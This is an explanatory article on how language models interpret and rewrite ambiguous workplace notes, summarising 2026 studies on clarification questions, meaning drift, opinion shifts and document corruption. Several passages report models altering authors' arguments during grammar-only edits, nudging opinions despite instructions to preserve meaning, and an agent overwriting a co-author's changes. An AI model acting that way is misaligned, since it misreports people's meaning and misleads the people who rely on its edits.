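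The rule assumes that whoever gets the question can answer it. A chatbot asks the person who pasted in the notes, who may know no more than the model does. If that person guesses, the model will treat the guess as settled, though it is still only a plausible reconstruction. The question has to reach the colleague or Dana to be settled.

### How often models ask

The models in published tests rarely asked for clarification when they weren't instructed to. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested ten models on 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a collection based on questions people had typed into Google. Annotators had labelled 575 ambiguous and 425 clear. "Who played Annie?", for example, is ambiguous because different actresses played the part in the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions.

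The researchers had each model answer the questions normally. Separately, they gave it a definition of ambiguity and asked it to judge whether each question was ambiguous. Another model, GPT-5 nano, then checked whether the normal answers contained a clarifying question. These are the results when the models saw only the question:

| Model | Judged ambiguous: ambiguous questions | Judged ambiguous: clear questions | Asked for clarification: ambiguous questions | Asked for clarification: clear questions |
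|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65.2% | 60.5% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.3% | 49.2% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 61.2% | 41.4% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% | 2.8% |
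| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.0% | 63.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

Nine of the ten models recognised more than half of the ambiguous questions when asked to judge them. In normal use, the models typically gave a direct answer more than 95% of the time, and none asked for clarification on more than about 5% of the ambiguous questions. Su and Cardie conclude that models can often detect that a question is ambiguous but don't show it.

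The table suggests that the models are worse at detecting ambiguity than this implies. Most of them also labelled about half or more of the clear questions ambiguous, and Qwen2.5-14B hardly distinguished the two kinds. With both kinds of question weighted equally, the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, classified 62% correctly, compared with 50% for random guessing. Some of the apparent false alarms may be correct. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) found that AmbigQA's lists of readings are often incomplete, so some questions labelled clear may have a second reading that the annotators missed.

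Su and Cardie also gave the models Wikipedia passages related to each question. The passages made the models' answers more accurate, but the models asked for clarification even less often. The share of ambiguous questions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet asked about fell from 2.3% to 0.3%, and for Claude 3.5 Haiku it fell from 4.9% to 2.4%. When asked to judge whether questions were ambiguous, GPT-4o recognised 62.4% of the ambiguous ones with the passages, compared with 80.3% without them. The researchers suspect that models treat supporting text as a sign that a question has an answer, without checking whether the text shows which question the person meant.

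Pasting in an email thread to help a model read a colleague's notes could cause the same problem. A thread that explains "can do fri" may make the model less likely to ask about "til legal back?", even if nobody in the thread mentions the lawyer. Su and Cardie didn't test notes, and a thread usually reveals more about a colleague's intentions than Wikipedia does about a stranger's. Still, it would be sensible to ask the model which points the thread leaves open.

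The models also tended to flag different kinds of ambiguity than people did. They often flagged that two people or things shared a name, but were much less likely than people to flag unclear scope, as in "Where did fighting happen in WWI?", where the answer could be a continent or a single battle. In the colleague's note, such a model might flag that it's unclear which Dana the colleague spoke to, but not whether "hold off on client" covers all work for the client or only the figures.

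Su and Cardie suggest that training causes this, because human raters reward answers that seem helpful and a model learns to hide doubts that don't earn a reward, but their experiment didn't test this explanation. The models they tested are also old by the standards of late 2026. The paper names Claude 3.5, although one table in its appendix lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, and the newest OpenAI model that answered the questions was GPT-4.1.

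Newer models also seem to answer ambiguous requests rather than ask about them. Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on ambiguous requests without telling them the requests were ambiguous. Both usually tried to answer straight away. On AmbigQA, GPT-5.4 made 0.81 wrong assumptions per conversation and Claude Opus 4.6 made 0.88, and fewer than a third of their conversations were free of both wrong assumptions and unnecessary questions. These measures differ from Su and Cardie's, so they don't show whether the newer models ask any more often.

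### Asking too much

It's easy to make a model ask more questions, but Dutta and colleagues found that this can make its final answers worse. They used three sets of ambiguous requests: AmbigQA questions, requests for information from a database and requests for charts. For example, "senior" in a request about senior employees could refer to age, rank or joining date. Each request came with hidden preferences that settled what the user wanted.

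Another language model simulated a user who had these preferences and talked to the model for up to ten turns. The user answered relevant questions, told the model to use its best judgment if a question was irrelevant, and corrected answers based on wrong assumptions.

The researchers gave GPT-5.4 several different instructions. The table shows the percentage of requests it eventually got right, with the number of wrong assumptions it made per conversation in brackets.

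| Instruction | AmbigQA | Database requests | Chart requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 63.5% (0.81) | 66.2% (0.89) | 69.5% (1.16) |
| Always ask, never assume | 59.8% (0.28) | 61.7% (0.34) | 70.1% (0.73) |
| Ask when sampled readings vary widely | 62.0% (0.86) | 68.5% (0.82) | 68.5% (1.13) |
| Follow eight rules for asking | 64.7% (0.68) | 68.7% (0.68) | 69.3% (0.93) |

GPT-5.4 asked most when told to ask about every ambiguity and make no assumptions. It then scored 3.7 points lower on AmbigQA and 4.5 points lower on database requests than it did with no guidance. It scored 0.6 points higher on charts, which could easily be chance, since repeated runs of another strategy varied by about 0.9 points. The average AmbigQA conversation grew from 1.9 turns to 4.2.

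Many of the extra questions were useless. The model asked users to confirm things it had already understood, or repeated a question in different words. After a user had explained what kind of "why" they meant, it sometimes split that kind into narrower ones and asked about those. A colleague who got several such questions about one short note would probably stop replying.

However, wrong guesses did much less harm in this experiment than they would with a colleague's notes. The simulated user had a definite intent and corrected every wrong assumption that the checking model detected, so GPT-5.4 could guess badly and still succeed on the next turn. Someone who pastes in another person's notes often can't tell that a guess is wrong, so the number of wrong assumptions matters more to them than the final score. Always asking cut that number by more than 60% on AmbigQA and database requests and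 by 37% on charts.

The eight rules were a compromise. To write them, the researchers had an automated system review 600 conversations, half with no guidance and half with constant questions, and look for recurring mistakes. Several of the rules would suit rough notes:

- Ask about all the open points in one message.
- Accept each answer as final.
- Follow well-established conventions without asking, unless the choice would change the outcome.
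- Don't assume the best-known reading when a less common one is possible.

With these rules, between 32% and 45% of conversations were free of wrong assumptions and unnecessary questions, compared with 20% to 36% with no guidance. Final scores barely changed, except for a 2.5-point gain on database requests. The rules came from conversations about the same three kinds of request, so they may help less with other kinds. The instructions also told the model that every request was ambiguous, which was true in the experiment. A model told the same about a colleague's notes may ask unnecessary questions about abbreviations such as "w" and "fri".

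### Estimating what a question is worth

The rule for asking depends on the chance of error, and one way to estimate that is to have the model read the note several times. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model can interpret a note differently on each run. If it interprets "legal back" as the legal department's reply in seven of eight runs and as the lawyer's return in the other, a rough estimate of the chance of error is one in eight.

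A method called Intent-Sim uses this spread of readings to decide whether to ask. Dutta and colleagues used it with GPT-5.4, which sampled eight readings of what the user might have meant and asked a question if their entropy, the measure of doubt from the first section, was above 0.5. If the entropy is in bits, a split of seven to one gives 0.54, so one differing reading is enough to trigger a question.

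The spread can also help to choose between questions. Suppose eight samples of "can do fri" come out like this:

| Reading | Samples |
|---|---|
| The writer can meet on Friday | 4 |
| Dana can meet on Friday | 2 |
| The writer can send the figures on Friday | 1 |
| Dana can send the figures on Friday | 1 |

The entropy is 1.75 bits. Asking "Who is free on Friday?" would separate the five samples about the writer from the three about Dana and remove 0.95 bits on average. Asking "Is Friday for a meeting or for the figures?" would separate six samples from two and remove 0.81 bits on average. Asking "Who can do what on Friday?" would remove all 1.75 bits and take no longer to answer.

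Entropy doesn't measure how much harm a mistake would do. The uncertainty between the two readings of "til legal back?" is the same whether an error would waste 20 minutes or lose the client. If getting the person wrong would hardly matter but late figures would, it is better to ask about the figures, even though the answer would remove less doubt.

A more serious problem is that the samples measure only the model's uncertainty. If the model interprets "legal back" as the department's reply all eight times, the entropy is zero, but the colleague may still have meant the lawyer. This may be why Intent-Sim helped GPT-5.4 so little. The model's wrong assumptions fell slightly on two sets of requests and rose slightly on the third.

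Tang and colleagues studied this limit by distinguishing the readings a question has from those a given model has information about and can answer. For example, the answer to "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. A model that has information only about the newer film has no basis for asking which film the user means. On average, even the strongest model they tested could give substantially fewer valid answers than the questions had.

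CircleClar estimates which readings of a question a model can reach. The model lists every answer it finds plausible, repeating this several times. For each answer, it rewrites the question so that only that answer should fit, such as "Who voiced the snake in the 1967 animated film The Jungle Book?" It then answers the rewritten question several times, and CircleClar keeps the original answer only if the model reliably gives it again. The model should decline to answer if no answers remain, give the answer if one remains, and ask for clarification if several remain.

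CircleClar was generally the best of the methods Tang and colleagues compared at choosing between these actions. With larger models, though, asking once for a list of all the plausible answers was often nearly as good. They scored each list from 0 to 100, with higher scores for more valid answers and fewer invalid ones. On ambiguous database requests, GPT-5.5 scored 52.0 with a single list and 48.6 with CircleClar. On AmbigQA, it scored 46.9 with a single list and 49.3 with CircleClar. Someone with a colleague's notes could therefore start by asking a current model to list the possible meanings of each unclear phrase, though these scores suggest the list will have gaps.

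The policy behind CircleClar suits factual questions better than notes. It counts the possible readings but ignores how likely each one is, so a model following it would ask about "legal back" even if the probability that the phrase meant the lawyer had returned were only 0.01. The model would also answer without asking whenever it could find only one reading. This is reasonable for a question about a film, because the model has nothing else to offer, but a colleague's notes may contain a phrase that two people in the office use in their own way. If the model knows only the ordinary meaning, it will silently substitute that for the intended one.

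### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

The companies that make the models publish documents describing how the models should behave. OpenAI's is called the Model Spec. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the current version on 29 October 2026 and lists "faithfulness to human intent" as one of the Model Spec's five core values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection explains how a model should use conversations, memories and other context to understand what people want.

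According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, OpenAI's Model Spec tells models to follow both the letter and the spirit of their instructions. If a request is ambiguous, the model should cover all the possibilities where it can, and seek clarification or offer a safer alternative when necessary. It should also check with the user when it expects they might not endorse their own request on reflection.

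The Spec also warns, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines people's agency by substituting its own judgment. If a user might later regret sending an angry email, for example, the model can mention this, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of the user's eventual choice as a decision the user has already made. By the same reasoning, a model shouldn't turn "hold off on client til legal back?" into a firm instruction because it expects the colleague to decide to hold off.

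This guidance is broadly similar to an older version of the Spec, which OpenAI (2025) has since replaced. That version told models to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent and to ask clarifying questions as appropriate. It gave the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and loses all their files.

Mowshowitz reports that part of the new advice is for models to work information from the context into their replies silently or naturally when possible. This makes sense when a model suggests a recipe to someone it remembers is vegetarian, but it could cause trouble with notes. If a model uses a calendar to decide that "legal back" refers to the lawyer's return, the reader needs to know it did so, because the calendar may be out of date.

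Anthropic's equivalent document is a constitution for its Claude models. The version published in January 2026 tells Claude to look for the most plausible interpretation of a request, reading it neither too literally nor too liberally, and to ask when there is genuine ambiguity. It also warns against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants. In one of its examples, someone who asks Claude to improve the flow of an essay probably doesn't want radical changes, so changing the content would be reading the request too liberally.

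These rules mostly concern the intentions of the person giving the instructions. When that person pastes in a colleague's notes, the model also has to consider what the colleague meant. A confident guess about "til legal back?" may seem to satisfy the user, who wants a clear paragraph, but only the colleague knows whether it is right. The user can reduce the risk of a wrong guess by telling the model that someone else wrote the notes and that the colleague's meaning matters more than smooth prose.

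Models don't always behave the way the companies' documents say they should. Dutta and colleagues found GPT-5.4 answering first and making wrong assumptions, even though OpenAI's Spec at the time already recommended clarifying questions. GPT-5.4 came out before the October 2026 revision, so that result doesn't show how well newer models follow the current text.

### How editors mark a guess

Copy editors usually correct spelling without comment, but when a correction could change the meaning, they send the author a query, often as a note in the margin. A good query is easy to answer. An author can answer "Until the legal department replies, or until the lawyer is back from leave?" in a word or two, but has to work out what the problem is if the query only says "Unclear".

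Scholars who edit ancient inscriptions and papyri can't send queries to their authors, so they mark their guesses in the text. Many of them use the Leiden conventions, named after the Dutch city where scholars agreed on them in 1931. The main marks would work on the colleague's note too:

| Mark | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Round brackets | The editor has completed an abbreviation | prob(ably) ok |
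| Angle brackets | The editor has added something the writer left out | ⟨I⟩ can do fri(day) |
| Square brackets | The editor has restored text lost through damage | hold off on [client], if coffee had covered the last word |
| Dot under a letter | The letter is damaged and could be another one | ḥold, if the "h" were smudged |

Editors of inscriptions can add a question mark to show that a restoration is doubtful. Because the editor's additions are marked, a reader can remove them and recover the words on the stone, which isn't possible with an ordinary paraphrase.

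Most people in an office wouldn't know what the angle brackets meant, and they don't need brackets to understand "prob". For everyday notes, square brackets and a question mark are probably enough, with the brackets kept for guesses that could change what somebody does. A person could give a model an instruction like this:

> A colleague wrote these notes. Rewrite them clearly, and expand abbreviations that have only one likely meaning. If you have to add a word or choose between meanings, put your choice in square brackets with a question mark. Don't turn questions into statements. Then list only the questions whose answers would change what someone does, with the possible answers to each, so I can send them to my colleague in one message.

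A good result for the note about Dana would look something like this:

> I spoke with Dana about Q3. The numbers are probably OK [in Dana's view?] but not final. Should we hold off on [sending them to?] the client until [the legal department replies?]? [I?] can do Friday.

The brackets make the paragraph uglier, but they let a reader who knows that the lawyer is away see which words to doubt. The list of questions should include whether "legal back" means the department's reply or the lawyer's return. If the colleague answers, that reading is authoritative and the model can remove those brackets, although the colleague may still want to confirm the finished rewrite.

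Readers sometimes ignore brackets. In 1989 Ernst Badian, a historian of the ancient world, criticised "history from square brackets", in which scholars based conclusions about the past on words that a modern editor had supplied. If trained historians can make that mistake, a busy manager can too, especially if someone copies the paragraph into an email and removes the brackets. If a guess could do serious harm, it is safer to leave the passage in the colleague's own words until they answer.

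The clarification studies didn't measure how well bracketed guesses work. Dutta and colleagues left out replies that offered several readings at once, because they treated such a reply as equivalent to several attempts. The false alarms in Su and Cardie's test suggest that a model could use too many brackets. A model can also bracket only the guesses it notices it is making, so it would probably leave a mistyped "Q3" unmarked.

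## Rewriting the notes: how an edit changes what is said

Even after a colleague has answered questions about a note, the model can change its meaning when rewriting it. In two sets of experiments published in 2026, models changed what people had argued, even though they were told to correct only the grammar or to preserve the meaning. How much changes depends partly on what the user asks for, how long the text is and how many times it goes through a model.

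### Four kinds of request

Some requests give a model much more freedom than others. The table shows invented rewrites of a line from the colleague's note, "hold off on client til legal back?", for four common requests.

| Request | What the model may change | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the grammar | Spelling, punctuation and the small words a sentence needs. It shouldn't drop or reorder anything unless the grammar requires it. | Hold off on the client until Legal is back? |
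| Edit minimally | Also words that are wrong or hard to follow, and repetition | Should we hold off on the client until Legal is back? |
| Paraphrase | All the wording and the order, as long as every point remains | Should we wait until Legal gets back to us before going any further with the client? |
| Expand into full prose | All of the above, plus reasons, links and background missing from the notes | I suggest that we delay sending the client the Q3 figures until the legal department has finished its review. |

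The first two versions keep both readings of "legal back". The paraphrase keeps only one, because it has to replace "back" and few other phrases are ambiguous in the same way. A paraphrase can therefore force the editor to choose a reading when a lighter edit would not.

Asking the model to expand the notes is the riskiest request because it needs material that the notes may not contain. If they don't give a reason for waiting, the model will probably supply one that is common in similar sentences. Here it has added the figures and a review that nobody mentioned, and has turned a question into a suggestion.

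Even correcting the grammar of rough notes can require a model to invent missing words, such as a subject for "can do fri". The experiments described below used essays, social media posts and working documents, which have far fewer such gaps, so their results may understate how much a model adds to a colleague's notes.

### Essays edited by people and by models

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compares models' edits with writers' own revisions. It uses 86 essays that university students wrote in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT. Each student wrote an opinion piece for or against self-driving cars, then revised it after receiving comments from a human expert. The researchers gave the first drafts and the experts' comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, and compared each model's revision with the student's.

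The researchers asked the models for five kinds of edit: a general revision, minimal edits, grammar corrections, completion of an unfinished essay, and expansion of the existing ideas. They based these on how people in a separate trial had used a chatbot for writing.

The main comparison used *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that similar content gets similar numbers. The researchers plotted each essay's embedding, a point in hundreds of dimensions, on a two-dimensional map. When students revised their own essays, the points moved a short way in various directions. The models moved the essays further and mostly in the same direction, into a part of the map with no human essays. GPT-5 mini moved them the furthest and Claude Haiku the least.

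Completion and expansion caused the largest shifts, as one would expect. But minimal edits and grammar corrections also moved the essays a long way.

The models also replaced far more of the students' words than the students did in their own revisions. The researchers measured this with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two texts use the same words equally often and rises as their word frequencies differ. The students' revisions typically scored between 0.2 and 0.3. Claude Haiku's general revisions averaged 0.476, and many of GPT-5 mini's scored above 0.7.

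Asking for minimal edits did surprisingly little to limit some of these changes:

| Type of word | Models, general revision | Models, minimal edits |
|---|---|---|
| Adjectives | 57% to 90% more | 40% to 87% more |
| Pronouns | 40% to 60% fewer | 31% to 56% fewer |

The students typically changed how often they used any given type of word by less than 5%. The missing pronouns could matter in a colleague's notes, because pronouns often show who did something or who held an opinion. If "she thinks the numbers are ok" becomes "the numbers are acceptable", the reader can no longer tell that this was Dana's view.

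While correcting the grammar of a draft about self-driving cars, Claude Haiku changed the author's argument. The author had argued that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", so perhaps America wasn't ready for the cars. Haiku changed the reason to nearly its opposite, "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". It kept the conclusion that America wasn't ready, but dropped the "perhaps" and added that this would last only until the country could introduce the cars efficiently.

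The new sentence doesn't make much sense, since small drawbacks are a reason to go ahead. A careful reader might notice the contradiction, but couldn't tell from the new version which half was the author's.

Other edits were harder to catch. One author supported self-driving cars but first set out four objections to them. In a general revision, GPT-5 mini replaced the objections with a remark that the technology was imperfect and needed development and regulation. The revision kept the author's conclusion, but a reader would no longer know which problems the author had considered. Even when asked to expand another essay, Gemini dropped a comparison with *Back to the Future* and added a vague sentence about the technology's "complex dual potential".

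Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that models often change what authors mean. The examples show that this happens, but we can't tell how often from the distances on the map. An embedding reflects style as well as content, so a more formal version of the same argument would also move on the map. All three models made the essays more formal, which could account for part of the shared direction.

The essays were also all about one topic, self-driving cars. The models tended to make them more favourable to the cars, and it isn't clear what the equivalent would be for notes about a client. All three were smaller, cheaper models, and their makers' larger ones may be better at keeping to a request for minimal edits.

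The experts' comments are another complication because some of them asked for changes to the content, so a model told to correct only the grammar was also given other things to improve. But when the researchers ran the edits without the comments, the emotional language changed even more, so the comments probably don't explain most of the shift.

### How writers felt about the result

Abdulhai and colleagues also ran a trial in which 100 native English speakers living in the United States wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. The researchers randomly assigned 45 of them to write without a model and 55 to write with the option of using GPT-4o mini however they liked. In the second group, 28 people generated little or none of their text with it, and the other 27 used it heavily.

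Heavy users rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice than people who had no model did. But they reported being about as satisfied with the result and having about as much difficulty writing it. Light users gave ratings similar to those of the group without the model.

Heavy users also wrote more essays that took no side. The proportion of essays that GPT-4o classified as neutral was 68.9% higher, in relative terms, among heavy users than among people without a model.

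This result is weaker evidence than a trial usually provides, because participants were randomly given access to the model but chose how much to use it. Someone with no strong opinion about money and happiness may have been more willing to let the model write the essay, and would have written a neutral one anyway. The finding about satisfaction is also less certain than it seems, because a comparison of about 70 people could easily miss a modest difference.

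Even so, a user's satisfaction is poor evidence that a rewrite has kept the meaning. The heavy users could at least tell that the essays didn't sound like them. Someone who pastes in a colleague's notes may not notice even that, especially if the notes are too short to show much of the colleague's style.

### Small shifts in opinion

Telling a model to preserve the meaning doesn't reliably prevent these changes. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) had nine models write social media posts from people's arguments or improve posts people had already written. They told the models to preserve the voice and meaning of the original. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and eight open models from the Llama, GPT, Gemma, Ministral and Qwen families.

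The texts covered 13 contested topics. The researchers scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) by comparing its embedding with those of human texts that annotators had labelled as for or against. They subtracted the original's score from the rewrite's. A model that preserved opinions perfectly would have an average difference of zero.

The improved posts were about abortion, atheism, climate change, feminism, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. Gemma 3 12B, one of Google's open models, made them more favourable on every topic except atheism, where it made them less favourable. The other models shifted the posts in broadly similar ways, although a few shifts were too small to distinguish from chance. Models also tended to shift posts in favour of gun control when writing them from arguments.

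Gemma's posts became more favourable to both Clinton and Trump, who were rivals in the 2016 presidential election. A political leaning wouldn't easily explain this, so part of the shift may be a general preference for positive wording. The self-driving car essays give this some support, as the models used 37% to 54% more positive words in them, although they also used 24% to 38% more negative ones.

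The main analysis left out rewrites that reversed a post's position, because users would probably notice and reject them. The shifts it found are therefore changes in how strongly a post supports or opposes something. Tsirtsis and colleagues imagine a user who writes that AI "might be a useful tool" for personalising education and gets back a call to "embrace the potential of AI". The office note "client seems ok w price" could become "the client is pleased with the price", which is still favourable but could lead someone to stop negotiating.

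A small shift can also grow if people keep rewriting the same text. Tsirtsis and colleagues describe a simple version of the effect with this formula:

f(x) = mx + (1 − m)ν

Here x is the opinion in the original text and f(x) is the opinion after the edit. The symbol ν (the Greek letter nu) is the opinion that the model leaves unchanged, and m, between 0 and 1, is how much of the original opinion remains.

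Suppose a note about a proposal scores 0.3, which is moderately negative. If ν is 0.7 and m is 0.9, one rewrite raises the score to 0.34, a change few readers would notice. But the score rises again if someone has a model improve the rewrite for an email, and again if a manager does the same for a report. After seven edits, it is 0.51, which is slightly positive. These numbers are invented, and the researchers didn't test repeated edits of one text. They used the formula to study social networks, where people adjust their opinions to the edited posts they read. There, the eventual change in average opinion can be much larger than the shift from a single edit.

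### What a high similarity score leaves out

Earlier experiments seem to contradict these findings. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrite thousands of texts, including essays, news articles, political speeches and stories from Reddit. They used 12 requests, such as making the text clearer, more concise or more formal. In 87% of cases, the similarity in meaning between the original and the rewrite was above 0.95, where 1 is the maximum.

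Sourati and colleagues concluded that the rewrites kept the core meaning but made people's styles more alike. Where the change was statistically significant, variation in writing complexity fell by 21% to 50%, depending on the model and the type of text. Nature Asia's press release about the study, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), also describes the models as making styles more similar "without changing the overall meaning".

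The score measures the angle between two embeddings. If a is the embedding of the original and b is the embedding of the rewrite, then:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds up the results. The bottom corrects for the length of each list when drawn as an arrow, so the result is the cosine of the angle between the arrows. A score of 0.95 corresponds to an angle of about 18 degrees, regardless of which direction the text has moved. Every rewrite in a collection could therefore score above 0.95 even if they all moved in the same direction, and a shared shift like this is what Abdulhai and colleagues and Tsirtsis and colleagues were looking for.

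The three studies' measures are sensitive to different changes:

| Study | What it measured | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sourati and colleagues | Similarity of each rewrite to its original | A rewrite that has lost much of the content or changed the subject | A wrong name or a missing "not" in an otherwise similar text |
| Abdulhai and colleagues | How far and in which direction each text moved, compared with the author's own revision | Models moving many texts the same way | Whether the content or only the style changed |
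| Tsirtsis and colleagues | How strongly a text supports or opposes something | A consistent push for or against | Changes that don't affect the opinion, such as a wrong deadline |

Sourati and colleagues also checked some of the rewrites themselves. Four of them rated 20 pairs of Reddit texts for similarity, giving an average of 2.97 out of 3. But the top rating allowed minor differences in information, and differences that are minor in a story can be important in a work note. The study's examples include several rewrites of a passage whose narrator is tied to a chair. In some, the narrator can twist from side to side, and in others only slightly. This hardly affects the story, but a similar change to how much of an invoice a client will pay could cause an argument.

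Making everyone's style more alike can also remove information. After the rewrites, classifiers that predicted authors' traits, such as age group and personality, scored about six points lower on average. Colleagues often infer things from style too. If someone who usually writes "great" writes "ok", a person who knows them may suspect a problem. A rewrite that uses "satisfactory" for both removes this clue.

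The three studies compared rewrites with the original texts, without checking with the writers whether the rewrites said what they had meant. They therefore tested faithfulness to the text, not recovery of the intended meaning. A faithful rewrite of a complete essay or post is usually close to what the writer meant, but a faithful rewrite of a note like "til legal back?" can be much further from it.

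### Long documents and repeated edits

Errors also build up when a model edits the same document many times. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) measured this in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* with DELEGATE-52, a test that covers 52 kinds of professional document, including accounts, recipes, subtitles and computer code.

The test uses pairs of edits that should cancel out. In one pair, a model splits a charity's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back into one file in date order. If it makes no mistakes, the final file contains the same information as the original, so nobody has to write out a correct answer for each edit. Each edit takes place in a new session, so the model can't look back at the original document when it reverses the change.

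Each kind of document has its own scoring program, which breaks the text into parts and compares them. For a recipe, it compares the ingredients, steps and tips. Changing 200 grams of butter to 800 grams lowers the score a lot, but changing it to 0.2 kilograms doesn't lower it. Laban and colleagues found that general similarity measures accounted for at most 25% of the variation in these more precise scores.

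The researchers tested 19 models on ten of these round trips, or 20 edits. The table shows the three best and, for comparison, the much older GPT-4o. A serious error is a round trip that lowered the score by at least ten points.

| Model | Score after 2 edits | Score after 20 edits | Runs with a serious error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 73.1% | 49.7% |
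| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% | 55.2% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 14.7% | 96.4% |

The three best models lost or damaged an average of 25% of the content by the end, and the average across all 19 models was about 50%. A few serious errors caused about 80% of the total damage. A model could edit a document several times almost perfectly and then ruin part of it, so a few good results aren't a reason to stop checking.

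The weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest mostly kept it but got it wrong. The second kind of error may well be harder to notice, because a wrong figure in an otherwise complete table looks like any other figure, whereas a missing section makes the document visibly shorter.

These edits were much harder than tidying up a colleague's note. The main documents were several thousand *tokens* long (a token is a word or part of a word), and the models also received irrelevant files. On documents of about 1,000 tokens, still longer than most notes, GPT-5.4 scored 97.3% after two edits and 91.4% after 20. On documents of about 10,000 tokens, it scored 90.1% after two edits and 59.9% after 20.

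Models also did worse at splitting, merging or sorting a whole document into categories than at making local changes. Correcting the spelling in a page of meeting notes should therefore be fairly safe, while grouping the same notes by project gives the model more chances to leave something out or put it under the wrong heading.

Irrelevant files caused some of the damage. Without them, GPT-5.4 scored 77.8% after 20 edits, compared with 71.5% when they were included. Earlier messages and a calendar can help a model interpret a note, but this result is a good reason to paste in only the messages and calendar entries that relate to the note.

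Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test and points out that many commercial systems add checks that can reduce these errors. That is a fair caveat, although someone who pastes notes into an ordinary chatbot may not have such checks. Scores after 20 edits have also risen quickly, from 14.7% for GPT-4o (November 2024) to 71.5% for GPT-5.4 (March 2026). Models released since then would probably do better.

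### Why models change more than users ask for

One explanation is that models tend to produce typical wording because they are trained to predict which words are likely to come next. When a model rewrites an unusual phrase, the original text makes it more likely to repeat that phrase, but its training makes it more likely to use a common alternative. If it uses the alternative, the rest of the sentence has to fit. This would explain why the model that Cai and colleagues tested on abbreviations tended to replace names with more common ones.

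Sourati and colleagues propose this explanation, and it fits their finding that the rewrites were more alike than the originals. But they didn't compare models with different training, so they didn't test the explanation.

Training on human ratings could have a similar result. After a model has learned to predict text, companies usually train it further to produce answers that people rate highly. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that this rewards writing that most people find convincing, whether or not it matches what a particular user meant. A rater comparing two rewrites of "nums prob ok" can judge which is clearer, but can't tell which is right without knowing what happened on the call.

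None of these studies tested that explanation either. A direct test would be to give one model the same editing tasks before and after its training on ratings. Without that comparison, it's hard to separate the two explanations, because both predict that models from different companies will move texts in similar directions.

Tsirtsis and colleagues tested whether a model's stated opinions were related to its edits. They asked each model to write a statement about each topic and compared the statement's position with the average shift in the posts. The correlation was 0.41, so stated opinions accounted for about 17% of the variation in the shifts. Atheism was an exception, because the models wrote favourable statements about it but made people's posts less favourable to it.

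In a further experiment, the researchers added political viewpoints to the models' instructions, and the shifts changed in the expected directions. For example, the shift in favour of abortion weakened and eventually reversed as the viewpoint became more conservative. This shows that a viewpoint in the instructions can affect an edit that is supposed to preserve meaning, but not why the models lean one way when given no viewpoint.

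The third explanation is that models often rewrite the whole text when they only need to change a few words, and they can make a mistake on every word they copy. Suppose a model copies each word correctly 99.9% of the time, and the mistakes are independent. The chance of at least one unwanted change is about 2% in a 20-word note but 39% in a 500-word document. If the model rewrote only the 20 words that needed changing, the chance would stay at about 2% however long the document was.

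Rewriting a whole shared file can also erase other people's changes. *RevGuard* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent asked to change a paper's title. While the agent works, a co-author revises another section. The agent then saves the full text it read earlier with the new title, overwriting the co-author's changes. The same thing could happen to meeting notes that several people are editing.

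The evidence on local edits is mixed. *RLDE* (2026) describes an editing system that can make only small changes and was penalized in training for changing the meaning. On writing by people learning English, it scored 4.9 out of 5 for preserving meaning, compared with 4.5 for GPT-4. It also had a lower rate of unnecessary edits (12.4% versus 22.1%), but GPT-4 scored slightly higher for overall quality. This suggests that restricting a model's edits can help, but the penalty may have caused some of the improvement, and GPT-4 is an old model.

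Laban and colleagues expected that tools might help too. They gave four OpenAI models basic tools for reading and writing files and running code, so that the models could change part of a document without rewriting all of it. All four did worse with the tools, by an average of about six points after 20 edits. But the models didn't use the tools mainly for local changes. Even GPT-5.4, which ran code more often than the others, wrote files itself in about half of its edits. The experiment shows that access to editing tools isn't enough, but it doesn't show how well a model would do if it could make only local edits.

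A few large failures caused most of the damage in DELEGATE-52, which suggests that the models sometimes mishandled the task as a whole. Copying mistakes also can't easily explain this pattern, because getting an occasional word wrong would cause small losses spread across many edits.

For a colleague's notes, a cautious approach is to ask for corrections without asking for a new version:

> Don't rewrite these notes. List the corrections you would make, showing the original words and your replacement for each one. Leave a phrase alone if correcting it would mean choosing between two meanings.

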